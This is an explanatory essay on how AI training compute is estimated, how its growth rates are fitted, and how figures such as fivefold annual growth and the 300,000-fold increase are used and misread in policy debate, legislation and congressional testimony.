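# How Compute Growth Statistics Become Proxies for AI Capability in Policy Debate

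## What training compute is and what people infer from it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers have estimated it for more than a thousand models and publish its growth rate. Governments now use it in law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, and a 2023 US executive order set reporting duties at an amount ten times higher.

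A training compute figure measures a resource that goes into a model. People who quote it in policy debates usually want to know what the newest models can do or how much harm they might cause. They use compute as a proxy because it is related to both, but the relationship is indirect, and how indirect depends on how some terms are defined.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A floating-point number is roughly a computer's version of a number with a decimal point, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. Training a large model takes so many FLOP that people write the totals as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP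 used ten times the compute of one trained with 10^25, although the two figures look almost the same.

FLOP, the number of operations performed in training, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that many developers have used for AI. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute figures, estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. At that speed, one A100 would need about two thousand years to perform that many operations. Developers finish in weeks or months because they run many thousands of chips at once.

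The word "compute" adds to the confusion because people also use it for chips and the data centres that house them. The US executive order, for example, set one threshold for the total operations used to train a model and another, in operations per second, for computing clusters. A cluster's owner can use it to train a model or to run an existing one.

### The life of a model

Training a modern language model starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) so that it gets better at predicting text it has not seen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The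 result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond to users in a helpful or appropriate way.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples or reward it for outputs that human raters prefer. They may also reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming. The last two methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties.

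Inference is the running of a trained model each time somebody uses it. It also takes computation, and the amount is now adjustable. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they use more computation on those steps. So a model's performance can still improve after training, even though its training compute is fixed.

Training compute excludes inference, but definitions differ on whether it includes post-training. Epoch AI adds pretraining and later fine-tuning together in its database. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning at the time typically used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes both. The choice made little difference to the total in 2024, but it makes more as developers use more compute for reinforcement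 learning.

### Frontier models and proxies

"Frontier model" has at least three meanings. Bengio and colleagues define frontier AI as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. Epoch AI ranks models by training compute and counts a model as frontier if it was near the top of the ranking when it was released. Several laws set the boundary at a fixed number of FLOP.

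These definitions pick out many of the same models, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Suppose a developer found a way to train with much less compute and built a model that beat every rival on every test. The model would be at the frontier as Bengio and colleagues define it, but it could fall outside Epoch AI's list and below the legal line because its training used too little compute.

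A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. A fairground that turns away riders under 1.2 metres uses height as a proxy for whether the harness will hold them. Height is quick to check, hard to argue with, and can be measured before anybody boards. Training compute attracts regulators for much the same reasons. A model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, but Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins and that outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can help to verify it.

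### One sentence, three readings

Policy discussions often include some version of the claim that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. The figure comes from Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, which in November 2026 put growth since 2020 at five times a year, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold over the period. People can interpret the claim as being about inputs, capability or danger.

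Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. It fitted this rate to the compute totals of models that ranked in the top five by compute when they were released, so "frontier" here means near the top by compute. The figure therefore describes inputs, namely how fast the largest training runs are growing. Most developers of leading models do not publish their totals, so Epoch AI has to estimate them, and its 90% interval is four- to sixfold growth.

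People who hear the sentence as a statement about capability take it to mean something like "AI gets five times better every year", which nobody has measured. It isn't clear what "five times better" would mean for a system that can write software and still make simple mistakes. Epoch AI tracks capability separately with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. The compute dashboard gives one steady growth rate for the whole period since 2020, while the index shows two rates that depend on how developers trained their models. The dashboard has no formula for converting a multiple of compute into points on the index.

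Researchers themselves sometimes encourage people to infer capability from compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) introduces training compute as "a useful proxy" for capabilities. An earlier Epoch AI article, from 2024, attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale, and concludes that compute is the best available predictor of broad capabilities. These statements rest on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's compute, data and size to how well it predicts text. The inference from compute to capability therefore has evidence behind it, but a compute growth figure does not provide that evidence.

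When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, the compute figure in Epoch AI's database is sometimes inferred from the model's test scores. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, therefore advises users to exclude those entries from any study of how compute relates to test scores. Otherwise the study would partly be comparing the scores with themselves.

Training compute is an input, and a model trained with less of it can still be more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including a set of PhD-level science questions.

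The third reading is that AI is becoming five times as risky each year, or that a model trained with more compute is more dangerous. This assumes that more compute means more capability, and also that more capability means more risk. Heim and Koessler argue that risk tends to rise with capability, because many abilities have harmful uses as well as good ones, and because people will use and rely on more capable models more widely, which raises the stakes when something goes wrong. But they also call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. Some models trained with a great deal of compute may be of little concern, and some trained with little may be dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a less direct one.

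That extra step involves facts about the world outside the model, which a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include. Two developers could train identical models with identical compute, and one might publish its model for anyone to download and alter while the other kept its own behind monitoring and filters. The danger of either model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well prepared the potential victims are.

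### Rates of growth and fixed lines

A trend figure such as "fivefold a year" is the rate at which training compute grows, while a threshold such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act is an amount of compute. Arguments about AI policy often move from one to the other as if they were the same sort of fact.

The total growth implied by an annual rate depends heavily on the start and end dates. Bengio and colleagues give two projections for the largest models in 2030, one in which training compute grows 125-fold and another in which it grows roughly 3,000-fold if the fivefold annual trend holds. Most or all of the gap may come from how many years each projection covers, since fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 over three years and by 3,125 over five. Uncertainty in the rate also compounds. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth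 by almost 8,000, and both rates lie within Epoch AI's interval.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less selective as training runs grow. GPT-4 was the first model at the scale of 10^25 FLOP, and for a while that scale was exceptional. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models at that scale. The first model Epoch placed above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, a little under two years after GPT-4. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold about every 17 months, and many more models then reach each new power of ten.

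Epoch AI distinguishes "frontier" models from "large-scale" models. The bar for "frontier" is relative to other models and rises as larger ones appear, while "large-scale" covers every model above 10^23 FLOP, whatever the year. A law that sets a fixed compute threshold works like the "large-scale" category, even if its title or preamble refers to the frontier.

The inference can go wrong in either direction. Somebody may cite fivefold growth as the reason to set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The growth rate can help predict how many models will cross that threshold and when, but it gives no reason to think that a model just above it can do something that a model just below it cannot. In the fairground example, an operator who knows that children grow six centimetres a year can predict how soon a child will be allowed on the ride, but the right height limit still depends on the harness. Somebody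 may also cite a model's crossing of the threshold as proof of a leap in ability, when the model has only reached a compute total that the trend had made likely for that year.

### From estimate to law and back

A compute figure that ends up in policy begins as an estimate for a single model, such as 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Researchers then fit a trend to many estimates, and witnesses and report writers cite that trend in hearings and official publications. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, list growth of "about 5x per year" among the drivers of progress in a document written for policymakers. Legislators choose a fixed amount of compute and put it into law.

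Officials, companies and journalists then have to decide what the line means, and the wording of the law matters a good deal. The EU's AI Act legally presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", so readers of the Act see the number paired with a warning of danger. The presumption is a starting point for regulators and can be wrong about a particular model, but the phrase "systemic risk" is easier to remember than that qualification.

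The last step is revising the threshold, since one that once covered a single model comes to cover dozens. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to handle large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. There is also an argument for lowering it, because better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute each year. A model below the threshold in 2030 may therefore be able to do more than one that exceeded it in 2023. Regulators have to decide what the threshold was a proxy for before they can choose whether to raise or lower it.

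## How a compute estimate and a growth rate are made

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how much compute a developer used to train a model. One multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it processed in training. The other multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. When a developer publishes enough detail for both methods, the two estimates tend to agree closely. Developers of the newest models often publish too little for researchers to use either.

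### Working from the size of the model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips multiply each of the model's parameters by another number and add the result to a sum, so making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore takes six operations for each parameter and each token:

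Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23.

If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, the tokens count twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If a model uses a tenth of its advertised trillion parameters on each token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute tenfold.

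### Working from the chips

The hardware method needs four numbers:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and it is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs.

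Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation the total would be 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^25. A wrong guess within the usual range therefore causes a limited error, but Epoch AI still prefers to count operations from the model's size when it can, because that method doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

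Other missing details can matter more. Chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely, so their peak speed depends on the number format. The developers of MedBERT, a model for medical records, reported training it for a week on one NVIDIA V100 chip, but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions make the total compute uncertain by a factor of four.

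Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model it released in 2023, for Epoch AI to try both methods. Meta used about 1.7 million hours of chip time on NVIDIA A100s, which at 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and multiplying those two numbers by each other and by six gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%.

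Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had made similar comparisons in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post usually cited as "AI and Compute". For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model trained on two graphics cards in five to six days, the hardware method gave 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP and counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17. Among their worked examples, the methods differed most for a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, giving 2.8 × 10^21 and 1.9 × 10^21. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

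### What developers no longer publish

OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and its training data, but for GPT-4, three years later, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the training run.

Epoch AI's database often lacks the figures used to estimate training compute. Of its 3,731 models, it has a parameter count for 64%, a number of chips for 23%, a training time for 15% and a utilisation figure for about 2% (63 models). It gives a training compute total for 38%. These percentages cover models of all sizes since 1950, and secrecy is a particular problem for the largest models. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) found that among the developers of reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.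 Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Its list of notable models with known compute runs to September 2025 but has no entry for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) identifies OpenAI as the only frontier developer to have published its computing capacity over time. OpenAI measured it in electrical power, reporting about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. But this capacity covers all of the company's work, and outsiders can't tell how much of it went into any one model.

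When none of the inputs to a direct estimate are available, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores. For each of many tests, it fits a curve to the results of models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the score of the model being estimated. It compares only models that developers trained with similarly efficient methods, since it would otherwise overestimate the compute of a more efficiently trained model. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models in a comparison of Chinese and other developers, and called the results more speculative than most of its estimates.

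Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three confidence labels, each corresponding to a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value is probably between a third of the estimate and three times it. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "Speculative". Taken literally, that puts the model's training compute anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice GPT-3's total, to about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run it knows of (xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26).

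Even the narrowest of these bands can leave it unclear whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of three either way gives a range from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25, so an outsider could not be sure whether the model is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The developer can make a much more accurate estimate from its own records. The European Commission (2025) describes the same two methods in an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the guidelines require estimates to be accurate within 30%.

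### Fitting a trend

Once researchers have compute estimates for many models, they plot the logarithm of each estimate against the model's release date and draw a line through the points, which is called a log-linear fit. The logarithm goes up by one whenever compute goes up tenfold, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the line rises by b a year, compute multiplies by 10^b each year and doubles every 3.6/b months. The line on Epoch AI's dashboard rises by 0.7 a year, which gives the familiar fivefold annual growth and 5.2-month doubling time.

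Epoch AI fitted a line to the training compute of 428 notable models released since 2010 and found growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although the headline above the chart gives 4.4. The line accounted for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and many models fall far from it. In May 2024, for example, Google DeepMind released the weather model GenCast, trained with 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and twelve days later OpenAI released GPT-4o, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 46,000 times as much.

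Errors in individual estimates partly cancel if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) allowed for such errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two, fitting the line, and repeating this a thousand times. But an error that gets worse over time doesn't cancel. Suppose that estimates were accurate in 2020 and that growing secrecy had pushed them down to a third of the true values by 2026. The fitted rate would then be too low by a factor of about 1.2 a year, so apparent fivefold annual growth would really be sixfold. A published interval does not cover this possibility, because it assumes that the estimates are unbiased.

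The interval also leaves out any uncertainty from the researchers' choice of which models to include. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any of several criteria. In 2024, one was having more than 1,000 citations. Its current rulebook, *Inclusion*, raises that to more than 5,000 and also admits models that were expensive to train, with a basic threshold of $1 million. Recent models have had little time to gather citations, so they may be more likely to qualify on cost. That could steepen the trend line, because expensive models use more compute.

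Another option is to follow only the record holder at each date, as Poleg's *Frontier training compute* does with Epoch AI's data. This running maximum can never fall, and a single unusual model can keep it high for years. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting models for that reason. Epoch AI's frontier trend instead follows a group of the largest models, five on its dashboard and ten in its 2024 study. The size of the group matters little, as Epoch AI tried every size from five to 20 and got growth rates between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. An earlier definition, which picked out models that were unusually large compared with others released around the same time, would have given 3.7 times a year on the same data.

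Measuring the typical model gives a very different growth rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, takes the median training compute of notable models in each year. The median rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper uses 1.35 as its growth rate for training compute and discards the larger number, which it attributes to the rapid arrival of language models. The median also depends on how many small models enter the list each year, so the largest models may have kept growing throughout.

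### Published rates since 2018

OpenAI's 2018 post, which brought wide attention to compute growth, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had increased 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (The first version gave 3.5 months, according to a quotation preserved by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting.) These figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which would take about five years at that pace. That is roughly the time between AlexNet, in September 2012, and DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017.

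The figure rested on 15 systems and depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's multiple implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5 × 10^20, around two hundred times less. The lower figure probably leaves out the simulated games that produced the system's training data, which used most of the computation. With that figure, the increase from AlexNet is only about 1,400-fold, a doubling every six months or so.

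In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov used AlphaGo Zero to argue the opposite, that growth had stalled. He found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute. If he had used the lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, he would have found that GPT-3 needed nearly 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. In their data, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. When they restricted the data to roughly the years OpenAI had studied, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, so the choice of years explains much of the disagreement. For the later years, from December 2017 to February 2022, they got 4.5 months. Both doubling times are shorter than the 5.7 months they found for the two periods together. The trend line for the later period starts about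 twenty times lower than the earlier line ends, which makes a single line through all the points less steep.

They also separated out a group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every 10 months. They chose these models by eye, then found a statistical rule that matched the choice, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

By 2024 the same line of work, now at Epoch AI, had 333 estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. The estimated growth in training compute ranged from 3.3 to 9.5 times a year, depending on the models and dates. For language models as a whole, it was 9.5 times a year from June 2017, when the design behind today's language models appeared, because they started small and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. After they caught up, around mid-2020, compute for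 the largest language models grew about five times a year. The AlphaGo systems again distorted the rate for the ten largest models of any kind, which since 2018 was 4.2 times a year without them and 3.3 with them. Epoch AI recommended summarising these results as four to five times a year.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 selected systems | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
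| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All milestone systems | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Unusually large systems | Late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
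| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Five largest language models at each date | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI checked its 2024 summary by projecting forward from GPT-3. With growth of four times a year, the largest model in March 2023 should have used about 10^25 FLOP, and with five times, about 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10^25. But GPT-4 was in the data used to calculate the rates, which weakens the check. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the frontier. At those rates, the largest model of March 2023 would have used between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

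Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in long-range forecasts. OpenAI's old rate had compute doubling every 3.4 months, compared with 5.2 months at the current rate. That is growth of about 11.5 times a year instead of five. Over five years, the old rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the current one by 3,125, a difference of about 65-fold. Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero to March 2023 would have predicted a training run of nearly 10^29 FLOP, thousands of times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI had warned that no one could tell from past trends how long the growth would last.

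The current rate has its own weakness, a shortage of recent data. At fivefold growth per year, the 10,000-fold increase since 2020 that Epoch AI reports would take 5.7 years, which suggests that the trend line mostly describes growth up to about 2025. If the trend had continued from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest training run by November 2026 would be around 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a run may exist, but no developer has published figures that would confirm it.

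### Other growth rates in circulation

Several other quantities in AI are growing exponentially, and people can easily mistake one for another when each appears as "compute growth". These are Epoch AI's current rates:

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
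| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | About 2 years |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | +14 points | Does not apply |

A developer's compute grows if the developer spends more or if each dollar buys more computation. Multiplying the table's growth rates for training cost and chip performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2 times a year, which is close to the growth in training compute. The match is only rough because the rates cover different periods. The rate for performance per dollar starts in 2023, and the gains have come in bursts as buyers moved to new generations of chips.

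Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They spread the price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of staff, energy and other equipment. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if that growth continued.

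The row for chip sales covers the whole industry, including chips that run models as well as chips that train them. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the rate of 2.5 times a year applies only since 2024. Quoting the 2023 rate as the industry's normal pace would overstate that pace by more than a factor of two. Growth also differs between companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

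The capability index rises by adding points, so a chart that puts it beside fivefold growth in compute compares additive growth with multiplicative growth.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Training compute has grown faster than chip speed because developers have also used more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI separated these causes for the largest models released since 2018. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. Together these multiply to about 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models are missing from each data series. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth.

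Growth in compute from longer training runs has a limit. A developer that starts a run largely commits itself to the chips and methods available that day, and both improve during the run. If the planned run is long enough, the developer does better to wait a month and start with better chips and methods.

Epoch AI calculated how long a training run must be before delaying its start becomes worthwhile. It assumed that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that better hardware adds another factor of 1.35. Together these let a dollar buy about four times as much training each year, or about 12% more each month. If a developer starts a 12-month run a month late but keeps the same finishing date, it loses about 8% of its running time but gains 12% in efficiency, so waiting is better. With a six-month run, the same delay loses 17% of the running time, so starting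 at once is better. The two effects balance for a run of about 8.6 months.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which would bring them to that limit in May 2027. The date is very uncertain (the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029), partly because Epoch AI had training times for only 38 models. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from five times a year to about 3.6. After five years, the largest model would be trained with less than a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

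Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but that growth has limits too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share were 20% and their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending on chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

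## How the figures reach hearings and government reports

A compute figure usually reaches legislators indirectly. Researchers publish a dataset and a paper, other organisations redraw the chart or repeat the headline number in annual reports and policy papers, and a witness or an official takes a sentence from one of those. Epoch AI makes this easy by letting anyone download and reproduce its database as long as they credit it. Our World in Data charts the same estimates for general readers, and the International AI Safety Report reports the growth rate to governments. Witnesses at hearings usually cite the figure to support a request.

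### The 300,000-fold increase

In the May 2018 post that reported the 300,000-fold increase, OpenAI described compute as one of three inputs to progress in AI, along with better algorithms and more data. It said it was counting compute because the other two are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It also noted that using a great deal of compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms.

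About six weeks later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented the figure to two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives. He gave a doubling time of three and a half months and said OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing kinds of hardware. He wanted to persuade the subcommittees to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman said nobody knew whether that much compute would be enough to produce AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out".

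To convey the scale, Brockman compared compute to a phone battery that lasts a day. After a 300,000-fold increase it would last 800 years, and after five more years of the trend it would last 100 million years. The comparison presents an input as a benefit. Longer battery life makes a phone better, but the first effect of more compute is to make a training run more expensive. In his spoken testimony, he also left out the figure's margin of error and the small number of systems it was based on.

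His forecast implied that compute would grow about 145,000-fold by mid-2023, but GPT-4 used only about 140 times the compute that OpenAI had attributed to AlphaGo Zero.

Representative Daniel Lipinski asked Brockman why he thought AGI might be closer than did the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Brockman replied that too much of the debate relied on emotion or intuition. He pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same years. The GAO's witness, Timothy Persons, answered that many specialists were "mildly skeptical", partly because there is no settled definition of the human intelligence that AGI would have to match.

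Other members inferred more than Brockman had claimed. Elizabeth Esty said "the advances" he had discussed made Moore's law "look puny", although he had been describing the size of training runs. Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, said that even without brilliant new algorithms there would be "a huge leap forward". He had used neural networks in the 1990s and thought the algorithms had changed little since then, so he was drawing on his own experience as well as the statistic.

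Brockman's 12-fold comparison came from the first version of OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which AI Impacts quotes. That version used a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months. The later version uses two years and gets a sevenfold increase, but the hearing transcript still has the 12-fold figure.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to the analysis and suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic researchers, since some AI research was becoming more expensive. Jack Clark made much the same case to the Senate Commerce Committee three years later. He had worked at OpenAI before co-founding the AI developer Anthropic, and was co-chair of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), he said that the compute required for the largest experiments had risen "by more than 300,000x" between the early 2010s "and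 today", and that few academics could still afford such work. His footnote cites OpenAI's 2019 addition.

The 300,000-fold increase covered only the period up to late 2017, almost five years before Clark testified. His statement was still true, since GPT-3 had used about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. But if compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase by September 2022 would have been tens of billions-fold. A senator could not have learned from the testimony that growth had slowed so much. Clark also changed "used" to "required", which makes the amount of compute developers chose sound necessary for the research. Elsewhere in the testimony he called GPT-3 a "frontier capability" because of its expense and complexity, treating the model's expense as evidence of its ability.

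Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 post and was Anthropic's chief executive by 2023, went further. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that one could roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said that the number of chips grew by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six to 20 times a year, or 30-fold to 8,000-fold over the two to three years he asked the senators to plan for.

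Amodei gave no source for the rates. His formula also omits the length of the training run, so the first two terms give operations per second rather than total training compute. Researchers call a similar product, physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, "effective compute", and treat its relation to what a model can do as a separate question. Amodei recalled that at OpenAI in 2018 he had been one of the first to document "this trend of smooth, rapid improvement". The 2018 post documented growth in compute. It included the belief that more compute leads to better performance, but no measurements of performance.

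### Epoch AI's four to five times a year

The second widely repeated figure is the summary rate from Epoch AI's 2024 study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper on the machines developers use to train models, repeats one of the results behind that rate, growth of 4.2 times a year for the largest models, with its 90% interval (3.6 to 4.9) and the years it covers. These details were needed to check whether the largest machines had grown as fast as the largest training runs.

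In May 2025 Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. CoreWeave (2025) told the committee in its written statement that the latest frontier models needed about 100,000 times as much compute as "one of the most popular and advanced" generative models of 2018, which it did not name. The footnote cites Epoch AI's study, which dates from May 2024 and could not have measured the models of 2025. The total is also higher than the study's growth rate of four to five times a year allows, since seven years at that rate comes to between about 16,000-fold and 78,000-fold. CoreWeave may have projected the trend forward and rounded up, or it may have compared two particular models.

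In its statement, CoreWeave cited the chipmaker Nvidia, its main supplier, for the scaling law that connects compute with performance, and called the relationship "exponential". In the next sentence, CoreWeave explained that each small gain in performance takes orders of magnitude more compute. So compute has to grow exponentially for performance to improve steadily, which is nearly the opposite of what many people would take "exponential" to mean here.

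Charts can also lose information when a report reprints them with new text. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a government-commissioned forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, reproduces Epoch AI's chart of notable models. The accompanying text compares current frontier models with Google's Word2vec, which used around 3 × 10^16 FLOP in 2013, and reports a billionfold increase. Word2vec was a poor starting point, because AlexNet had used about 16 times as much compute a year earlier. The increase from AlexNet to GPT-4 is about 40 million-fold. OpenAI had listed Word2vec among important results that needed only modest compute, so it left the model out of its trend.

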